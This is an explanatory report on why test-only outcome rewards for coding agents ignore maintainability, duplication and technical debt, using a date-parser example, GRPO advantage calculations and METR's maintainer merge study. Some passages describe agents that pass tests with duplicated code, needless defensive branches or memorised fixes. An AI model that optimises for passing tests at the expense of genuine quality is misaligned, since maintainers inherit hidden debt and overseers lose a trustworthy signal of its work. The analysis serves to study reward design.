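# Maintainability, Duplication and Technical Debt as Costs That Outcome Rewards Ignore

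## What are technical debt, duplication and churn, and how are coding agents rewarded?

Developers usually keep working on a program after its first release, to fix bugs, add features and adapt it to changes in the systems it works with. *Maintainability* is how easily a later developer can understand, change and extend the code. A growing share of new code comes from *coding agents*, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps to finish a task. The people who build these agents often train and score them on whether the finished change passes its tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one, so code that is hard to maintain can still pass.

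### One date parser or two

Take an accounting program that imports bank statements. It already contains a function (a named piece of code that other code can call) for turning written dates into values the program can compute with:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

Given the text 07/10/2026, the function returns 7 October 2026. Someone then asks for a second feature that imports supplier invoices, which have dates in the same format. One author finds `parse_date` and calls it from the new invoice code. Another author doesn't know the function exists, or doesn't look, and writes the same lines again in the invoice file as `read_invoice_date`. Both versions import invoices correctly and pass the feature's tests.

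A year later the firm switches all its paperwork to the American date order, with the month first. In the version with one parser, a developer swaps two words in one line, which changes both imports. Several old tests then fail because they expect the day first. Some of them are invoice tests, so a developer who was thinking only of bank statements immediately learns that invoices depend on the same function.

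In the version with two parsers, the developer makes the same edit, sees the bank-statement tests fail, updates them, and appears to be done. The invoice tests still pass because the copy still reads the day first, as those tests expect. An invoice of 10 July, written 07/10/2026, goes into the books as 7 October. Nobody sees an error until an invoice is dated after the 12th of the month, when the copy takes the day for the month and the import crashes. A developer who remembers the copy avoids these errors, but still has to find it, edit it and test it separately.

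Copying the function isn't always the worse choice, because the harm it does depends on what happens afterward. If only the bank had changed its format, having two separate functions would have been convenient. If no format ever changes, the copy may never cause extra work.

### Maintainability in ISO/IEC 25010

The standard vocabulary for maintainability comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition divides software product quality into nine characteristics. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reprints that edition. Maintainability, one of the nine, is how effectively and efficiently a product's intended maintainers can modify it. It has five parts: modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability.

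*Analysability* is how well a developer can assess what an intended change will affect, trace the cause of a failure, or identify the parts that need to change. The second parser reduces analysability because the program now reads dates in two places and neither file mentions the other. *Modifiability* is how well a developer can change the product without introducing defects or lowering its quality. According to a note in the standard, analysability can influence modifiability. This happened with the misdated invoice, where the developer introduced a defect by failing to find a place that needed the edit.

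A table in the standard also shows that eight of the nine characteristics significantly influence a product's primary users. The exception is maintainability, which influences the people who maintain the system. So even before there were coding agents, a customer trying out the invoice import could not have told the two versions apart.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code, applies these categories to source code. Correctness, which researchers measure with tests, represents one characteristic of the standard, while readability and maintainability, which include naming, structure, complexity and documentation, represent another. Kadam deliberately never combines the two into a single score.

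### Technical debt

The debt metaphor is older than the standard. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, described how a small team grew a prototype into a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities, rewriting its mature parts many times. Cunningham worried about the temptation to skip the rewriting. He wrote that immature code may work and satisfy the customer completely, but too much of it makes a program impossible to master. He compared releasing such code to borrowing, writing, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, the interest is the time developers spend working with code that isn't quite right.

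Cunningham's report mentions debt, interest and repayment but not *principal*. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016), the report of a week-long seminar of researchers, practitioners and tool vendors, defines principal as either what the author originally saved by taking the shortcut or what it would cost now to replace it with a better solution. For code that already exists, the second meaning is the one that matters. *Interest* is the extra cost that builds up while the shortcut stays: slower work, new defects, and more expensive new code where that code depends on the old. For the date parser, the principal is the few minutes it takes to delete the copy and call `parse_date` instead. The interest is the second search and edit each time the format changes, plus the wrong entries in the books if somebody forgets.

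*Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives the example of a new feature that would take four days to add if the project had a clear module structure, but takes six because the structure is confusing. The extra two days are the interest, and the five days it would take to clean up the structure are the principal. Cleaning up first would raise the total for one feature from six days to nine, but would lower the total for three similar features from eighteen days to seventeen.

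Fowler also notes that the metaphor is inexact, because a lender charges interest as time passes, while bad code slows developers only when they have to work with it. A team can therefore safely leave an ugly but stable part of a program alone. He also holds that nobody can measure this extra work objectively, though a team can estimate it with low accuracy. In his example, the two days of interest are the difference between how long the work takes in the existing project and how long it would take in a tidier one that no one built. Anyone who wants to penalize an author, human or machine, for technical debt needs some way to estimate that difference.

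Definitions of technical debt vary. *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* (Nielsen, 2020) quotes a 2009 video in which Cunningham objected to bloggers who took the metaphor to mean writing code poorly now and intending to do a good job later. He had meant writing code that reflects the author's current understanding of a problem, even if that understanding is partial. The seminar's wider definition covers any construct in the design or code that is expedient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible. Avgeriou and colleagues add that developers often take on such debt unintentionally. The wider definition is more useful for agents. In this sense, technical debt is the extra future work that a change causes when it meets an immediate need in a poor way. An agent unintentionally adds such debt when it writes a second parser because it never searched for the first.

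### Duplication, churn, refactoring and complexity

Since future work is hard to observe, researchers mostly count things they can observe now.

*Duplication* is identical or nearly identical code in more than one place. Programmers call the repeated pieces code clones. `parse_date` and `read_invoice_date` are clones even though their names differ.

*Churn* is code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after it was written. "Soon" has no agreed meaning, so each study sets its own time window, as the analytics company GitClear does for its reports. If a colleague removes the second parser three days after it was added, those lines count as churn under a two-week window. The removal also improved the code, so a high churn figure may reflect poor first drafts, conscientious cleanup, or both.

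*Refactoring* means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. For example, a developer might move `parse_date` into a shared file, point both imports to it and delete the copy. The program still parses every date as it did before. Developers usually reduce the principal of technical debt by refactoring.

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through code. For an ordinary function, it equals the number of decision points plus one. `parse_date` has no decision points, so its complexity is 1. Adding a line that returns nothing when the text is empty raises it to 2, and also adding a check for dashes in place of slashes raises it to 3. The rationale, given in O'Reilly's *Real-World Maintainable Software*, is that a function with more paths is harder to reason about, and that the resulting misunderstandings lead to bugs. Low complexity does not rule out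 duplication, though, since the second parser has a complexity of 1 and is a pure duplicate.

Complexity and the share of duplicated lines are *static metrics*, which a tool computes from the text of the code without running it. Churn also requires the project's history. How well any of these metrics tracks real maintenance cost has to be tested empirically, and Avgeriou and colleagues give an early reason for caution. In the examples they collected from industry, the most significant debt came from design trade-offs, which measurements of code quality do not detect.

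### How a coding agent works, and how its work is scored

A *repository* holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. A coding agent starts with a copy of the repository and a written task, such as adding a way to import supplier invoices. It searches the files, opens some of them, makes edits, runs the program or its tests, and reads the output, repeating these steps until it submits a change or uses up its budget. The agent will find `parse_date` only if it searches for something like it, but it can finish the task without finding it.

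In an ordinary project, the author would next submit the change as a *pull request*, a proposal for others to review before it enters the project. In the *code review*, another developer reads the proposal, usually as a list of added and removed lines, and comments or asks for corrections. A *maintainer*, someone responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it. A reviewer who knows the program well may point out that it already has a date parser. The list of changed lines won't help much in spotting the duplicate, because it shows the new copy but not the untouched original.

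Automatic scoring puts tests in the place of this review. The usual method turns a real change from a project's past into a task. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used it to make 300 tasks from 50 Python repositories. They restored each repository to its state just before the change, $S_0$, and wrote an instruction describing the required behaviour. They kept the developer's own patch, which leads to the state $S_1$, for checking the task. The agent never sees that patch, nor the *hidden tests* that will score its work. These tests come in two sets, which have to satisfy

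$$T^{\text{F2P}}(S_0) = \text{Fail}, \qquad T^{\text{F2P}}(S_1) = \text{Pass},$$

$$T^{\text{P2P}}(S_0) = T^{\text{P2P}}(S_1) = \text{Pass}.$$

The *fail-to-pass* tests (F2P) check the new behaviour. One might check that an invoice dated 07/10/2026 is imported with the date 7 October, and it would fail at first because the program can't import invoices yet. The *pass-to-pass* tests (P2P) check that old behaviour still works, and here they would include the existing tests for bank statements. In benchmarks of this kind, an agent is normally counted as solving the task only if its code passes both sets.

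Tests built this way are designed not to measure the code's structure. Two human reviewers checked every instruction that Pan and colleagues wrote. Their criteria included that the instruction must not prescribe the developer's implementation and that each hidden test must check behaviour the instruction requires. These criteria are fair, since an agent may find a different solution that works just as well, but they also mean that the author of the second parser gets full marks. Pan and colleagues also left out commits that only refactor, because they have no observable effect on behaviour. They could hardly have included them, since a pure refactoring has no fail-to-pass test. An agent that trains only on tasks of this type therefore never gets one whose whole purpose is to tidy the code.

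The tests also no longer separate the top systems from one another. Kadam reports a leading score of 97% in September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the most cited benchmark of work on whole repositories. OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark by then because of contamination (test problems had leaked into training data).

Pass-to-pass tests can catch some of the problems that an agent's change causes for later work. Pan and colleagues distinguish two kinds. One is *code debt*: the change may pass its tests, but the code is harder to build on, as with the second parser. The other is the *inherited test failure*, a test of earlier behaviour that already fails in the code from which a later task starts. If the author of the invoice import had accidentally broken the reading of bank statements, the next developer would inherit that fault. A pass-to-pass test can catch it when the change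 is made, provided that someone has written a test for that behaviour. Such a test can't catch the second parser, because adding it breaks no existing behaviour.

In reinforcement learning from test results, a model attempts each training task many times. A program runs the tests on each complete attempt (a *rollout*) and returns a score, the *outcome reward*. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored above the average for that task, and less likely to act as it did in those that scored below.

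Both versions of the invoice import would earn the same reward of 1. The date format changes a year later, long after that reward was used to train the model. If the extra work a change causes always comes after scoring, does anything make the agent avoid it?

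## Does a reward for passing tests put any price on code quality?

Training first converts the outcome reward into an *advantage*, which is how much better a rollout scored than the average attempt at the same task.

### From reward to advantage

A common training method that does this is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, set out the calculation for a reward based on tests. If rollout $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, which is 1 or 0, then for a group of $n$ attempts at the same task,

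$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j, \qquad A_i = R_i - \bar{R}.$$

The mean $\bar{R}$ is the group's pass rate. Every passing rollout gets an advantage of $1 - \bar{R}$ and every failing one gets $-\bar{R}$, regardless of anything else about the code.

Suppose a model attempts the invoice import eight times, and four attempts pass the tests. Two of those four call `parse_date`, and the other two contain a pasted copy of it.

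| Outcome | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, calls `parse_date` | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Passes, pastes a copy | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Fails | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces a rollout, and Dong and colleagues apply it to everything the model wrote during that rollout. Training therefore applies the same +0.5 to the search that turned up the existing parser and to the code the model pasted in instead of using that parser.

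The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. For a pass rate of $p$, each passing rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The division changes how much one task counts relative to another, but all passing rollouts in a group still get the same advantage. This is also true if the reward uses a different scale. For example, the training experiment in *CodeContests+* (2025), a collection of tests for competitive programming problems, gave +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise.

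If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Dong and colleagues keep only groups of attempts that include both passes and failures. A test-only reward therefore provides no training signal once a model reliably solves a task, even though the quality of its solutions is the main thing it could still improve.

### How common test-only rewards are

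*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to software work. It sorts their rewards into five types: execution (whether the code compiles and passes tests), similarity to a reference answer, success at retrieving the right code, test coverage, and preference (human or model judgments of qualities such as readability). Execution rewards are the most common, although preference rewards are growing fastest. Of the eight systems listed for fixing reported issues in repositories, four use only execution rewards. Another adds a learned judge to execution rewards, but only to choose among finished patches.

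The survey probably understates how common plain test rewards are, because Masud and colleagues left out papers that use only a generic success signal without analyzing it. That would exclude a paper that rewards passing tests but doesn't examine that reward.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the technology company Xiaomi, describes a system that turns existing codebases into training tasks. It removes the code for one feature and has an agent write a description of the missing behaviour and hidden tests for it. The team built 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases and trained the model MiMo-V2.5 on them, with 32 rollouts per task. Each rollout received a reward of 0 or 1 from the tests, and no second model judged the code. The pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%, which is a good practical reason to train this way.

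Like Pan and colleagues, Ye and colleagues kept code structure out of the tests. A reviewing agent replaces tests that depend on internal structure with tests of behaviour, and the system rejects a task if no such replacement exists. A hidden test therefore could not require an agent to call `parse_date`.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar reward. For tasks built from real pull requests, a script runs the tests on the final state of the repository and returns pass or fail. The Qwen Team calls unit tests scalable and relatively robust, but says they cover "only a thin layer of intent." It added a quality judge to this training, which checks that each task's instructions are clear and that the tests match them, but does not grade the agent's code.

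Test-only rewards are common in published research, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the rewards they use to train their own coding models, so outsiders can't tell how much test-only rewards shaped the most widely used agents. Practice can vary even within one company. Dong and several co-authors also work at Xiaomi, and their method ranks the passing attempts by quality.

### When the reward favours one habit over another

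A reward that ignores quality does not necessarily make quality worse. It could have no effect on quality, it could favour good code weakly by some indirect route, or it could push the model toward worse code. A short calculation helps to tell these apart. Within a group, the average advantage of all rollouts that share a habit, such as pasting, is

$$\bar{A}_{\text{paste}} = (\text{pass rate of the rollouts that paste}) - (\text{pass rate of the whole group}).$$

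Suppose four of the eight rollouts paste the parser and four reuse it. If two of each pass, both habits have an average advantage of zero, and training favours neither. If three of the reusing rollouts pass and only one of the pasting rollouts does, reuse has an average advantage of +0.25 and pasting −0.25. If the pass counts are reversed, training favours pasting by the same amount. Chance will affect the result in any single group, but over thousands of tasks its effects should roughly cancel out, leaving the lasting differences in pass rate.

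A test-only reward indirectly rewards or penalises code quality whenever quality changes the chance of passing. The tasks and tests determine how strong this effect is and whether it favours good code.

### Indirect prices on poor code

Pass-to-pass tests penalise breaking old behaviour, such as the bank-statement import. Over many tasks, this should encourage agents to check what else uses a function before changing it. In CodeMidas, though, each test covers a specific requirement in the task description, so an agent that damages an unrelated feature may lose no reward.

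Training might also encourage an agent to explore the repository more. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct requests to read or search files that the agent made before its first edit. The average rose from 27.2 early in training to 40.1 late in training. An agent that reads more of the repository has more chances to find an existing date parser. But among attempts at the same task and stage of training, those with more exploration passed only 0.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 3.7), so the reward may have had little to do with exploration itself. Ye and colleagues also did not measure whether the later patches reused more code.

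Some training systems adjust the reward for length, so passing rollouts can earn different rewards. Length here means everything the agent writes during the attempt, and the finished patch may be a small part of that. Suppose two of the four passing attempts are long and lose 0.1 of their reward. The group mean falls to 0.475, so the short passes get +0.525 and the long ones +0.425. Whether this helps quality depends on why the long attempts were long. The penalty favours reuse if the agent spent its time writing and debugging a large new parser, but it favours pasting if the agent spent its time searching the repository until it found `parse_date`.

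The length of an agent's reasoning may be a poor predictor of the length of its code. Kadam cites a finding that GRPO can artificially lengthen a model's responses, especially incorrect ones, but knows of no study that directly measures whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

Models also pick up habits from the human code they are trained on. Programmers sometimes reuse a function and sometimes copy it, and a model trained on their repositories will do both. If neither habit affects the pass rate, reinforcement learning will not systematically favour one over the other. Some methods also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, which preserves its bad habits along with its good ones. Masud and colleagues list this technique, called KL regularization, among those usually combined with execution rewards.

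Developers can supply a more direct signal in a separate stage of preference training. The Qwen Team, for example, trains on feedback from people using its coding agents and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark. A user who notices a second date parser may complain about it, and the model can learn from the complaint. But many users will check only whether the invoices import correctly. Preferences also have biases. Kadam cites a study of training on human feedback in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses, and rewarding length gives a model little incentive to write less code.

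In a long task, the agent may have to do some of the extra work that its own technical debt creates. Suppose a task requires the invoice import and then, in the same session, a switch to American dates throughout the program, with the tests running only at the end. An agent that pasted in a second parser instead of reusing the first now has to find and change both. If this lowers its chance of passing from 50% to 45%, the average advantage for pasting is 0.05 lower than for reuse. The gap between any pass and any failure is 1.

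That incentive is real but weak, and it is hard to learn from. Ye and colleagues allow up to 500 turns in a rollout and use a single advantage for all of them. The decision to paste might be one step among hundreds, many of which affect the result more. The extra work it causes also affects the reward only if it comes before scoring. In CodeMidas the median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines, so many tasks may end before the agent's early choices make its later work harder. SlopCodeBench has the right structure, because agents repeatedly extend their own solutions, but it is a benchmark, not a training method.

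### Can test rewards push toward worse code?

The argument that they can starts from a slightly different invoice task. Suppose some suppliers write dates with dashes, which `parse_date` can't handle. A careful developer would extend the shared function to accept both formats, but bank statements use it too, so a mistake could break tests that used to pass. An agent that copies the function and changes only the copy avoids this risk.

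If pasting therefore passes more often, training favours it. Suppose three of four rollouts that paste code pass, and one of four that extend the shared function. Relative to the mean reward of 0.5, pasting averages +0.25 and extending averages −0.25. In this case, the pass-to-pass tests would discourage good edits to shared code as well as careless ones.

A similar argument applies to defensive code. An agent that can't see the hidden tests may add branches for inputs that nobody mentioned, in case a test uses them. An unnecessary branch usually doesn't lower a pass-or-fail reward, and occasionally it makes an attempt pass that would otherwise have failed. Dong and colleagues list redundant fallback logic and scattered special cases among their signs of a lower-quality patch.

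Both arguments are inferences from how the reward works, and there are good reasons to doubt how far they apply. When an existing function does the job, calling it is probably the safest choice, because somebody has already tested it and a new version could contain a mistake. The reward should therefore discourage changes to shared code much more than simple reuse. This effect should also weaken as models improve, because an agent that almost never breaks anything when it edits a shared function gains little from avoiding the edit.

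Researchers could settle this question by training a model with passing tests as the only reward, having the original and trained versions solve the same tasks, and comparing the structure of the passing patches. They would need to compare only tasks that both versions solve, because the trained version will also pass harder tasks, whose solutions may be longer and more complex for that reason alone. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, and the closest ones measure something other than maintainability.

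*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares results before and after GRPO on a model that had already learned from example solutions. With a correctness-only reward, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 39.6%, while verification precision, which this reward did not target, rose only from 26.8 to 28.5. When the reward also covered verification, precision reached 41.7 and the solve rate 43.0%. Verification precision therefore did not get worse when the reward left it out, but it improved far less than it could have. Maintainability might behave differently, because verification bears directly on getting the right answer.

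*RLPF* (2026) compares the speed of programs written by two versions of a model, trained with the same data and settings but different rewards. When the reward covered only correctness, 36.6% of the model's correct programs were no faster than the baseline. When the reward included performance, the figure was 15.0%. This supports the claim that test rewards neglect other qualities, but it can't show that they made the programs slower, because neither version was compared with the model before training. Each version was also trained only once, with the same random seed, so some of the difference may be chance.

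There is little evidence that test rewards actively make code harder to maintain. But under the reward formula, clean and messy code get the same score if both pass the tests.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of unmeasured work

Economists studied a similar problem long before coding agents existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone whose job includes both work that is easy to measure and work that is not. In one of their examples, a factory worker who earns a piece rate, a fixed sum per item, may produce more items of lower quality or, if the employer checks the items, neglect the shared machines. In another, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

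In their model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the measurement is exact, the best piece rate for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the worker's personal cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose $B_1$ is 10, $B_2$ is 6 and the worker drops half a unit. The best piece rate is then $10 - 6 \times 0.5 = 7$. If effort on one task doesn't affect effort on the other, the best rate is 10. If each extra unit of measured effort instead adds half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best rate is 13.

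Rewarding measured work harms unmeasured work only when the two compete. For a coding agent, passing tests and writing good code compete when searching for existing code uses up a limited number of turns, or when tidying a shared function risks breaking a test. They help each other when a cleaner structure makes the rest of the task easier to finish. Whether they compete or help each other depends on whether good code passes the tests less often or more often.

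Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an asset, such as a machine, whose value depends on how well a worker looks after it, and they assume that nobody can measure the change in value. If the employer owns the asset, strong rewards for output lead the worker to neglect it. Strong rewards do less harm if the worker owns it, because the worker then bears the loss in value too. A codebase is an asset of this type, and a coding agent in training is like the worker who doesn't own it.

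The analogy doesn't extend to motives. The worker in the economic model dislikes effort beyond some point, knows the pay rule and decides where to put the effort. A language model isn't paid and can be trained without information about the reward rule. Training strengthens whatever preceded a pass, so it can weaken a good habit only if some attempts lack the habit and pass more often than the attempts that show it. A worker can decide to neglect a task and do so immediately, but neglect in a language model would have to build up over many updates.

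Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known remedy doesn't carry over to GRPO either. They show that when the unmeasured work is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. In GRPO, a constant reward would make every advantage zero, so the model would learn nothing. A model's closest equivalent to the workers' willingness is the set of habits it has already learned from human code and earlier training.

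Another remedy, monitoring quality, is easier to apply to software. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay piece rates often also monitor the quality of the work carefully. Software maintainers do much of this monitoring when they decide whether to merge a change, but a reward based only on tests leaves out their judgment.

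## How much code that passes the tests would maintainers refuse to merge?

One way to find out what a test-only reward misses is to ask maintainers whether they would merge patches that passed their tests. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, did this in March 2026 with patches from SWE-bench Verified and concluded that maintainers would refuse roughly half of them. The share refused for poor maintainability is smaller, because some of the refused patches didn't work.

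### METR's review by maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers of three Python projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2024 and 2025.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the date of each task. METR did not tell them where any patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check the tests themselves. Those 31 covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid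 patch in only one of them. METR therefore counted all failing patches as refused.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 patches that human developers had written and that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably over small matters. METR treats 68% as full marks and divides each model's merge rate by it:

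$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of attempts that maintainers accept}}{0.68}.$$

For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's counts imply that about 56% of all attempts passed the tests, so the adjusted gap means maintainers would refuse a little over four in ten passing patches, which METR describes as roughly half.

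The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high. The human baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. A rough recalculation with those two extremes gives a gap of 18 to 30 points, so there is still a gap, but its size is less certain than the standard error implies.

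The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them could come from the projects' standards or from one reviewer being stricter than the other.

### Why maintainers refused

The reasons fall into three main categories. *Core functionality* means the patch has bugs or doesn't properly fix the reported problem. *Breaks other code* means it damages something else in the project. *Code quality* covers verbose code and code that doesn't follow the project's standards.

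Of the reasons maintainers refuse to merge code, only poor code quality bears on maintainability. If an invoice import gets some dates wrong, that is a functional error that a more thorough hidden test would have caught. Pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch damage to other code. Better tests could therefore remove much of the gap between passing the tests and being merged, without any measure of quality, so "half would not be merged" overstates the quality problems that test-only rewards ignore.

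METR charts the share of each reason without giving percentages, but it describes how the reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core faults in more of its passing patches. The merge rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed, and maintainers refused them only for their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

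GPT-5 had 61 passing patches in the sample and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, yet METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Maintainers can evidently see a clear difference in code quality between models that do about equally well on the tests.

Code quality is still a loose category. It can include both a formatting slip that a tool fixes in a second and a duplicated function that causes trouble for years, and reviewers may not be able to tell which changes will cause problems later. The category also misses some cases because each refusal has only one main reason, so a patch that is both faulty and badly structured may appear only as faulty.

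### Limits of the review

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. A refusal in this study therefore means that the patch was not ready as submitted. METR says it is not claiming a limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The measure is still fair for studying rewards, because an outcome reward also scores a single attempt that no reviewer has corrected.

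Other conditions were unrealistic too. The maintainers had no continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request), though METR told them the patches had passed tests. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognized a human patch that the project had already merged. The agents benefited because METR deleted their leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to hold missing tests against them. The study covers only one benchmark and one agent program.

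### An earlier trial on larger changes

Seven months earlier, METR's *Research Update* (2025) reported a smaller trial in which the human patches averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The 18 tasks came from two mature repositories, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and took human developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 points).

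METR staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, then reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged none of them mergeable, but 11 of the 15 had also failed the tests. Of the four that passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems such as brittle or hard-to-read code, and one had a fault in its core function.

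The reviewers estimated that a developer would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing patches mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. If the project merged the patches unrepaired, that repair time would be the principal of the resulting technical debt. METR calls these estimates very rough and notes that both repositories have unusually high standards.

In one example, the task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string while treating an emoji made of several characters as one unit. The human version calls a function that counts these units. The agent wrote a new helper that collects the boundaries between them, then calculated the count from those. Its code sets the count to the number of boundaries plus one and then checks whether the count is zero. The count can't be zero, so that branch can never run. No test of the function's behaviour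 can detect the useless branch, but later developers who read the code have to work out that they can ignore it.

### Are merge rates improving?

The 2026 study provides good evidence of a gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow.

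Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew the stronger conclusion from the same data that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the merge rates, a steady rise, a single step up and no change, by fitting each to part of the data and predicting the rest. No change had the lowest error, with a Brier score (a form of average squared error) of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

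Five models are too few to support that. The square roots of the scores give typical errors of about 11 percentage points for the rising line and 10 for the flat one, so the flat line is only slightly better. It also has an advantage when data are scarce because it requires estimating only one number. And the merge rate can stay flat while models improve, as with Claude Opus 4, whose patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

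Joel Becker, a co-author of the METR study, is more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a twofold to tenfold gap closes quickly. This would follow if the qualities maintainers look for improve as fast as the abilities the tests measure, but METR's trend data are too noisy to show whether they do.

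### FrontierCode and the models of 2026

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025, and the best later models score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified. According to Kadam, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The contamination behind that decision could also distort a maintainer review, since a model that has memorized the merged fix may reproduce code the project has already accepted.

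*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that builds maintainers' standards into the scoring. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for the AI company Cognition, spending over 40 hours on each, and also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be merged, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A patch that meets them all gets a weighted score that includes lesser matters such as style and readability.

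The grader checks behaviour with tests and also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. A language model grades code quality by comparing the patch with the maintainers' written criteria. Each task's author looks for loopholes by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution.

In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For a warning of two lines, the maintainer wanted code of this form:

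```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something closer to this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream. If a developer later redirects warnings to a file, the second version will send only the first line there, and the rest will still go to standard error. Lu and colleagues classed this as a blocker. It is the same kind of fault as the second date parser, and it would pass a test of today's behaviour.

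When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder edition in October, and gives these scores for newer models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
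| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The reference solutions in the new edition change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1, and the criteria are stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on version 1.1 and by 19 on the new edition. Models that score similarly on smaller changes can score very differently when the changes are larger and the criteria are stricter.

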